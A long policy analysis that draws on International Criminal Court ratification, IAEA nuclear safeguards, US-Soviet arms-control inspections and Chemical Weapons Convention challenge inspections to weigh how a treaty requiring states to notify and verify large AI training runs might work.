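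That second decision gave doubtful governments another chance to bargain. The Kampala text lets a member opt out by a declaration, as Kenya and Guatemala have done, and excludes the nationals of states outside the Court. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered members that had neither ratified nor opted out. Britain and France were among the governments that wanted such members excluded. In December 2017 the members accepted that position and activated the Court's jurisdiction from 17 July 2018. Members now in effect have to opt in, because the Court cannot prosecute a member's nationals for aggression until that member ratifies, unless the UN Security Council refers the case. A special meeting in July 2025 did not agree to widen the jurisdiction.

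### Which states join the ICC

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, examined how quickly 189 countries ratified the Rome Statute between 1998 and 2007. They grouped the countries by whether each was a democracy, broadly defined to include partly free states, and whether it had fought a civil war between 1990 and 1997. They then compared each group's likelihood of ratifying at any given time with that of autocracies without a recent civil war, controlling for differences such as the size of the armed forces.

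| Group | Likelihood of ratifying, relative to peaceful autocracies |
|---|---|
| Democracies without a recent civil war | 12.6 times |
| Autocracies with a recent civil war | 2.8 times |
| Democracies with a recent civil war | 0.37 times |

Peaceful democracies risked little by joining the International Criminal Court. Autocracies emerging from civil war also joined quickly, although their leaders had more to fear from a prosecutor. Simmons and Danner think some of these governments wanted to end the violence but could not convince their enemies of this. By exposing themselves to prosecution, they made a promise of restraint more credible. A democracy with a recent civil war needed this less, because its own courts, press and elections could hold leaders to account. Simmons and Danner also found that ratification by the least credible states was associated with tentative steps towards peace,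 though a government that already wanted peace might have taken those steps anyway.

*Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* reaches the opposite conclusion about the autocracies, reporting that those with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to avoid the Court, while peaceful democracies were the most likely to join. The two studies agree about the peaceful democracies, which were more than four times as likely to ratify as the violent autocracies even in Simmons and Danner's results.

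A violent autocracy may also join the ICC to use it against rebels rather than to restrain itself. Johns and Parente (2022), in *The Politics of Punishment*, argue that international rules often bind rebels as well as governments, while a dictator can limit how courts apply them to his own side. Uganda asked the ICC to investigate a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army. The prosecutor replied that he would look at all crimes in the north of the country, but his arrest warrants named only rebels. Simmons and Danner report that governments with civil wars still under way were not especially likely to join, though they should have been if they mainly wanted a weapon against current enemies. That weakens the cynical explanation but does not exclude it, since a government may join to prepare for the next rebellion.

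States with larger armed forces were slower to ratify the Court's statute, while ratification by others in their region had no measurable effect. *A New Moral Hazard?* found that countries readier to intervene in foreign civil wars and send peacekeepers ratified earlier, so some governments accepted the Court even though their soldiers were often at risk. An AI agreement might find similar supporters among countries that already contribute to joint safety testing. The holders of the most computing power resemble the states with the largest armies. If Simmons and Danner are right, outside review should appeal most to a government that wants an agreement but has regulators whom foreigners do not trust. The United States could say that its courts and press already provide a check. China would have more credibility to gain, but only if it cared more about reassuring rivals than about keeping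 its laboratories closed.

### Should an AI agreement let states consent later?

Suppose A and B sign their notification treaty in 2027 and agree that a court may hear disputes about it from 2032. One argument for the delay is that governments accept stricter rules when they do not know whom the rules will hurt. In 2027 neither A nor B can be sure which of them will have the larger data centres in 2032, or which will be accusing the other. Teitgen's allies similarly did not know which country might next lose its democracy.

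In AI this ignorance is only partial, because the United States and China already expect to be the main defendants. States may also refuse despite it, as Britain did in 1950, even though it thought the Convention would trouble it less than others. And B may accept a court that opens in 2032 because it expects to have finished its training runs by then. At five months per run, its 20,000 chips could complete 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP in five years. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would take only about 4 × 10^23 in 2032, so when the court opened, training a model of the same ability would fall far below the treaty's threshold.

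A and B could reduce this danger by delaying only the court's jurisdiction. Their duties to give notice and keep records would begin in 2027, and from 2032 the judges could hear claims about any training run since 2027. Colombia's declaration, by contrast, permanently shielded war crimes committed during the waiting period from the International Criminal Court. B would find the stricter version less attractive, but A would learn something about B's plans if B refused it.

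Supporters of delay can also argue that trust grows with use. Britain's experience partly supports them, since it renewed its acceptance even after a run of defeats. By July 1985 the Court had found violations by Britain in 12 cases. The official papers record more irritation than trust, but leaving had become more politically damaging. That took about 15 years and a steady supply of mostly modest cases. An AI court might get only one case in a decade, about something a government considered vital.

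Some country also has to accept review first. Britain accepted petition 15 years before France, and in 1985 the Court had yet to decide a case against France. Britain's defeats gave France no advantage over it, but a country that opened its data centres early might reveal its methods to rivals that were still waiting. The Convention's drafters dealt with a milder form of this problem by setting minimum numbers. Petition could not begin until six states had accepted it, which happened in July 1955, and the Court needed eight. Denmark, which accepted both in 1953, therefore had no reason to fear being the only defendant. An AI agreement could provide that review starts only once the United States and China have both accepted it, but a condition that names particular states can block a treaty for decades, as it has blocked the nuclear test ban.

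The case for a fixed date is stronger. Colombia's exclusion ended in 2009 without a vote in its parliament or a new conference, whereas the members who left jurisdiction over aggression to a later decision got a narrower jurisdiction. The Institute for Progress suggests that governments develop inspection methods first and decide on their use later, which would give them a similar chance to narrow the commitment. If the treaty set a date, B's government in 2032 would have to act to escape the court, and explain why.

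The Philippines announced in March 2018 that it was leaving the ICC, a month after the prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Its departure took effect a year later, as the Rome Statute requires, but the court kept jurisdiction over alleged crimes committed while the country was a member. Police in Manila arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. By then he had left office and fallen out with his successor, who chose to hand him over.

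A rule of this kind would deter B from leaving only if the court had acquired jurisdiction before B left. If the treaty required one year's notice, B could announce its withdrawal at the end of 2030 and leave before the court opened. If it required five years' notice, the same withdrawal would take effect at the end of 2035, giving the court four years to hear A's claim. But a government that asked for a delay because it was unsure about the court would probably see five years' notice as the commitment it had hoped to postpone.

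## Nuclear inspections and the limits states set on them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of nuclear material in about 180 countries. Most of them must admit its inspectors because they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which every party except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China gives up nuclear weapons. The treaty has no clause sending disputes to a court, so the Marshall Islands needed the optional clause for its disarmament cases. But the inspections, known as safeguards, rest on a separate agreement between each state and the agency, and that agreement provides for binding arbitration.

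### How inspectors account for uranium

The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities once the material is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. It must keep records for at least five years and report changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time the operator of a plant measures everything on site and compares the result with the books:

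material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and finds 1,046 kg at the end, 4 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly inaccurate, so the agency reports the margin of error with the shortfall. Inspectors check the books, take their own samples, seal containers and use cameras to monitor the plant between visits.

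Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed this amount. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors tracking AI chips would have the same problem in a country with a million chips.

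The IAEA Statute provides for access to all places at all times, but the template for safeguards agreements allows much less. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and examine records. They are limited to 50 inspector-days a year per reactor, averaged over the country, and must usually give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, though some visits can be unannounced. If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can request a special inspection at other locations, but it needs the state's agreement to enter them.

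### Trade secrets, submarines and the five nuclear powers

In the 1960s West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose their nuclear industries to foreign competitors. The template protects against this in several ways. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and a state can make inspectors read sensitive designs on its premises instead of sending them copies. It can also ask for a special accounting area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out. State B could ask for something similar around its training software.

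A state may reject any inspector the agency proposes, and the Board of Governors steps in only if repeated refusals hinder inspections. In 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons but not every military use of uranium. A state may therefore withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. It must promise not to use the uranium in weapons, agree with the International Atomic Energy Agency on when inspection will stop and resume, and keep the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the uninspected uranium. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Brazil and Australia, which both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the agency on such arrangements.

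The five recognized nuclear powers have no duty to accept inspections. President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian facilities to inspectors, mainly to show West Germany and Japan that they would not be at a commercial disadvantage. By 1989 all five had made voluntary inspection agreements. Each decides which facilities to offer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has little money to spare for countries that already have nuclear weapons, inspects only a few of the facilities offered.

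The nuclear arrangement is a poor precedent for AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power and neither has ever had to accept nuclear inspections. The MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict training in both countries and elsewhere. That would reverse the nuclear arrangement, in which the strongest states inspect others through the International Atomic Energy Agency and choose which of their own sites to open to inspection.

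India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Fisher (2023) explains that their inspection agreements cover only named material, equipment and facilities, and that a supplier usually insists on such an agreement as a condition of sale. The United States could sell B 20,000 chips on the same terms. B would open one data centre to inspectors and keep the rest of its computing private, but A would learn nothing about chips that B had made itself or bought elsewhere.

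### What arbitrators may and may not decide

If the agency and a state cannot settle a dispute over their safeguards agreement by negotiation, either can demand arbitration. Each appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side fails to appoint anyone within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to make the appointment. The tribunal's decision binds both. States adopted this arbitration clause with few changes, as East Germany did in an agreement printed in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972).

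The IAEA template excludes the most important question from arbitration. The Board may find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons, and neither that finding nor any action the Board takes on it can go to arbitration. The Board does not have to prove that the state diverted anything, so a government can cause this finding just by keeping inspectors out. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but no tribunal checks whether the Board has done so. In urgent cases the Board can also demand immediate action while an arbitration is under way.

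The IAEA Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the ICJ unless the parties agree on another method. The Board can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it. But only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so a government that objected to a Board finding could not sue the agency there. It would have to present its complaint as a dispute with the governments that voted for the finding.

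The disarmament treaties that Vermeer and Akande examined all avoid compulsory jurisdiction, but their sample leaves out the IAEA Statute, which provides for it. The common claim that arms control avoids courts is therefore too strong. Governments did not let judges decide whether a state might be cheating, but they agreed that arbitrators could settle lesser questions, including whether inspectors need to see an additional building. No state is publicly known to have used the arbitration clause, so it is unclear how well it works.

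If B had an agreement like this with an AI agency, arbitrators could decide whether B's two linked training runs counted as one, unless the Board had already made a finding. Only B and the agency would be parties to the agreement, so A could not start the case itself and would have to persuade the agency to take up its complaint.

### Iraq, North Korea and the sites nobody declared

In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when inspectors photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment.

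North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

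The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea suspended its departure one day before the notice ran out. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors, but that deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared in January 2003 that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Because a safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty, leaving also ended the agency's right to inspect. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. If an AI agreement had the same notice period, B could announce its withdrawal on the day it started a five-month training run and be free of inspectors for the last two months.

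The IAEA concluded from both cases that checking declared material was not enough. It could make some changes under existing agreements, but others required new legal powers. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components, and what each building on a nuclear site is for. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. Under managed access, the state may cover equipment or switch off screens as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

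More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, which is a high number for a voluntary agreement, but North Korea never signed one and Iran never ratified the one it signed.

### Iran's retreat from inspection

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, as the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* records. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021 under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. It stopped when relations with the West got worse. After 2021, inspectors could still visit declared nuclear material but no longer saw the workshops where centrifuges were made.

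On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran said it suspended cooperation because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because it was concerned for the safety of its sites.

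The Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board took 15 months to report Iran. A resolution in June 2026 demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The Board voted for referral on 9 September, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

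By then the inspectors had lost track of a large amount of uranium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the agency's estimate that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%. The agency says it believes more than 200 kg is at one site, but it can't go there to check. It has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to visit. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

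During 2026 Iran admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. In November the agency reported that it could not "conclude that there has been no diversion" of the material Iran had declared, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That wording closely matches the finding that the agency's Board can make without having to defend it before arbitrators.

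Iran argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while other countries are attacking it (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Russia and China back Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). They also said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning (quoted in Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

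Under the template, if a state decides that unusual circumstances require further limits on access, it and the agency must promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. Iran therefore has a good case for escorts, delays and limits at dangerous sites, but not for keeping inspectors out for a year and a half. Iran had also declared the plants that Israel and the United States bombed, and inspectors had visited them. A tribunal on access could not settle that grievance. A government deciding whether to hand over a list of its largest data centres is likely to take the bombing into account.

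The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the Security Council veto. Any participant could trigger the return of earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China reject the move as invalid. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism if each great power accepted in advance a penalty that it could not later block.

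### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate without an agency that both trusted. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes their talks in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Both had seismic stations that could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

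Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, not seismologists' calculations. More visits would reduce the American fear of cheating but increase the Soviet fear of spies. The two sides also disagreed about how the visits would work, so a compromise on five might not have been enough.

American opponents of a test ban emphasised decoupling, in which a state explodes a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. This was physically possible, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the size of the cavity and whether anyone noticed the digging. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that opponents could always assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and call the whole treaty unverifiable. Someone could make the same argument about a training run spread across fifty small data centres.

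In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others from outside their territory. The treaty still allowed underground tests. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but the arms race continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A and B could make a similar bargain by requiring notice only of runs at single large sites, which satellites can help to find. This would be useful, but it would encourage B to split its work between sites.

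### Counted inspections between Washington and Moscow

By 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept much more inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that year, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It gave each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections, as did New START, the 2010 treaty that limited longer-range weapons.

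| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| Short-notice inspections by each side | 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, ending after 13 years | 18 a year |
| Disputes | Special Verification Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| End | The United States left in 2019 | Expired in February 2026 |

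With a quota, the two sides settle the argument of 1963 in advance. The inspecting side can choose any listed site without showing grounds for suspicion, and the other side knows the maximum number of visits it must accept. Under the INF Treaty, each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it.

Inspectors could check missiles without learning how the weapons worked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different radiation pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Under New START, the host country covered the warheads on a missile,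 and inspectors counted the shapes under the covers.

Neither treaty gave a court or arbitrator any role. Disputes went to a commission in which the two governments met in private and could decide only by agreement. This can work if both want an answer. Under an earlier treaty, signed in 1972, the Americans asked such a commission about unexpected Soviet silos. The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts, and American intelligence eventually confirmed it.

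A treaty commission is of little use if one government has decided to keep cheating or to leave. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the facts, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after the two sides had carried out 328. In 2022 Russia refused to resume them and called off a meeting of the New START commission. It then suspended its participation in the treaty during the war in Ukraine. The United States declared that Russia had broken the treaty, but there was no other body to which it could take the complaint.

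A quota of visits would very effectively reduce arguments between A and B about access. If A could visit B's declared data centres twice a year, it would not need to reveal the satellite images or informants that made it suspicious. But a commission could not resolve their disagreement about linked runs unless one of them conceded.

### A network without inspectors

Negotiators did not complete a ban on underground tests until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have all ratified it. In 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

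The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect, but its monitoring network already operates. Signatories pay for more than 300 stations that detect shocks, sound waves and radioactive particles, and they all receive the data. The stations picked up each of North Korea's six declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's organization cannot send inspectors to a site until the treaty takes effect, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an inspection.

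Scientists from many countries spent about 20 years developing and testing ideas for this network before politicians reached agreement. Daley takes this as evidence that rivals can work on verification before deciding to accept any limits, though he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Governments may like such work partly because it commits them to little. The test ban has had a monitoring system for almost 30 years but still does not have its inspectors.

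### Uranium compared with chips

Many proposals for AI treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. The comparison holds for some purposes.

| | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium, which few plants can make | Advanced chips, which few factories can make, though companies have already sold millions |
| Visible site | Reactors are easy to see, but an enrichment plant can fit in a tunnel | A large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, but a developer can split the work |
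| Measurable threshold | 25 kg of uranium-235, which hardly changes | 10^26 FLOP, which produces a more capable model each year |
| Military boundary | Weapons forbidden, other military uses allowed | The same chips and sometimes the same model serve both |
| Evidence left behind | Traces of uranium that inspectors can find years later | Records the owner may delete, and weights that anyone can copy |

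One point in favour of the analogy is that a training cluster is an industrial installation. Daley notes that it draws power, moves data and depends on a concentrated supply chain, all of which inspectors can observe. Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than uranium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so an inspector who counts 19,996 where the register lists 20,000 knows that four are missing, whereas a small shortfall in uranium could be a measurement error. Nobody can make an advanced chip in a tunnel from ordinary materials, either.

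But counting the chips only shows what they could have done. Uranium stays in a plant's accounts until the plant uses it up or ships it out, and inspectors can measure it again a month later. In Iran, they found uranium particles at sites where work had ended long before. Computing leaves no such material behind, so if B wipes its logs after the suspected run, A can inspect the building closely and find the chips but no trace of the run.

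Inspectors of training would therefore have to watch continuously. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. Monthly visits would catch B's five-month run on 20,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, between one visit and the next. Someone might also recover stolen uranium, because it remains a single object, whereas B could copy the finished weights in a few hours. Daley comments that an inspectorate that discovers a run at that stage has supplied information but not a warning. The template's five-year record-keeping rule would help with disputes about the past if an AI agreement applied it to meter readings and logs.

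The threshold is a worse problem for the nuclear analogy. A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1972, so the agency has never had to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting smaller facilities, as AI inspectors would. Help Net Security adds that outside inspectors cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave, such as whether it would escalate a conflict. But the article accepts that computation leaves a measurable footprint, and it suggests tracking military AI computing much as inspectors now track nuclear material. The analogy therefore works better for a duty to give notice of a large training run than for a promise that the finished model is safe.

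The submarine rule offers a partial solution for chips in military use. B could take 5,000 chips out of inspection for its air force and declare only their number and the dates. Those chips could do about 44 million chip-hours in a year, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million, so A could be fairly sure that B was not hiding such a run on them. If B repeated the exemption the next year, the total would reach 88 million and A would lose that assurance. The exemption would therefore need a cumulative limit below 69 million chip-hours, which armed forces that wanted to train large models would not accept.

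Daley discusses an agreement almost identical to the one between A and B, under which states declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. He fears that better monitoring could make such an agreement harder to reach. If A's analysts can use AI to work out B's research schedule from power readings, B will release fewer readings. A will then be less certain that B is complying, critics in A will demand more access, and B will grow more suspicious. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether B is complying and lets B check what information has left the building. Inspectors have done this by covering warheads, but Daley admits that nobody has shown it can work for large-scale computing against a hostile state.

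He also points out that Washington and Moscow accepted a fixed number of inspections when each could already destroy the other and a few extra missiles would not have changed that. But a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to slow down or give notice, and only the country that is behind will want inspectors. The United States and China are therefore most likely to agree while neither is sure that a lead would last.

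## Chemical and biological weapons: one inspection system accepted, one refused

An AI data centre is more like a chemical plant or a biological laboratory than a missile silo, because private companies own most such sites and use them for ordinary business. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, inspectors visit private factories, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a plan to add some, and the United States rejected it in 2001.

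### Routine visits to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not parties. The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

Many poisons have peaceful uses, so the convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research and similar purposes. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. Schedule 3 covers chemicals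 such as phosgene, which factories use in huge quantities to make plastics. The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

Governments must declare the relevant plants every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations "first hand", according to DESNZ, the British energy department, which prepares companies for these visits. They give Schedule 2 plants 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours. They give Schedule 3 plants five days' notice and normally stay no more than one day.

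The convention also limits inspections of Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants to a combined annual total, for each country, of three plus 5% of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites would receive at most 20 visits a year, so if inspectors chose at random, each site would have a 2% chance of a visit in any year and about an 18% chance over ten years. The limit spares companies a lot of trouble, but a cheat could reasonably expect to escape a visit for a long time.

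Members can change the schedules without renegotiating the whole convention. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after a poisoning in England that Britain blames on Russia. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to lower its computation threshold as training became more efficient.

Chemical companies helped write the rules. Their trade associations advised negotiators, and several companies opened plants for trial inspections before the treaty existed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because members would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members in 2000. The main American trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so five days before it took effect.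 An AI agreement could offer developers a similar incentive if its members sold advanced chips only to each other.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

The American Chemical Society lists three kinds of inspection: routine visits to declared sites, investigations of alleged use, and challenge inspections, which can take place at any location in any member state. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, encourages a government that suspects another of a violation to ask for an explanation first. The other government then has ten days to answer. But a government may request a challenge inspection without asking for an explanation.

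A state requesting an inspection names the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the suspected breach and the information behind its suspicion. It sends the request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-member Executive Council. The inspected state must be told at least 12 hours before the inspectors land which site they want to see.

The council has 12 hours to block a request for a challenge inspection that it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Blocking requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither of the two states concerned may take part. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that an absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against blocking. If the council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. Nuclear inspectors have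 no comparable power under an ordinary safeguards agreement.

In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the inspected state has not declared the site, the requesting state draws a perimeter around the area it wants inspected. The inspected state may propose a different perimeter as long as it encloses the whole of the first (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

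| Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state knows the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | It has begun to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours | It has accepted the perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours | It has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours | It has given them access inside |

The rules allow 36 hours for the journey to the site and another 72 for negotiating the perimeter. With the advance notice, a state can have five days before inspectors enter. Inspectors watch the exits as soon as they reach the site and may check departing lorries, but they may not search private cars or people on foot.

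Once inside, inspectors have up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. The state must allow as much access as it can, but under the rules for "managed access" it may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can limit laboratory tests to whether a sample contains chemicals on the schedules or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipe. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the state hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

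Britain practised this at its own government facilities. According to Tucker, one lesson was that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". The requesting state may send an observer, and in another exercise the person playing this part had been given a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he then called a press conference and accused them of hiding the truth.

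The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and show the inspected state a draft of the final report within 20 days. They must describe what they found and how much access they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the requesting state did abuse that right, it may have to pay for the inspection.

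This procedure would need major changes before A could use it to investigate B's suspected training run. Five days is enough time to delete training logs, and the managed-access rule that lets a chemical company log off its computers would keep inspectors from seeing the main evidence in a data centre. An AI agreement would have to require B to preserve its records from the moment it received notice.

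### Why has nobody asked for one?

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. An optimist can say that the threat has worked, because governments will not risk building a secret weapons plant if they know inspectors can go anywhere. John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for arms control, made part of this case in 2002 when he called challenge inspections a deterrent as well as a way to establish facts.

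Deterrence is a less convincing explanation because governments kept accusing each other. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. None of the three requested an inspection. Tucker gives several reasons for such restraint. A request may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state may make a request in return. If the first inspection missed a real violation, other violators would have less to fear.

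Practical problems add to that risk. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The inspection required 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying there could each take only ten per day. The OPCW had no aircraft of its own and found chartering too expensive. The experts suggested sending a small advance team, which would have to watch the gates until everyone else arrived.

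In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets. An inspection would have carried less risk of escalation, but Syria would have had days to clear any site, and a clean report could have helped it deny the attack.

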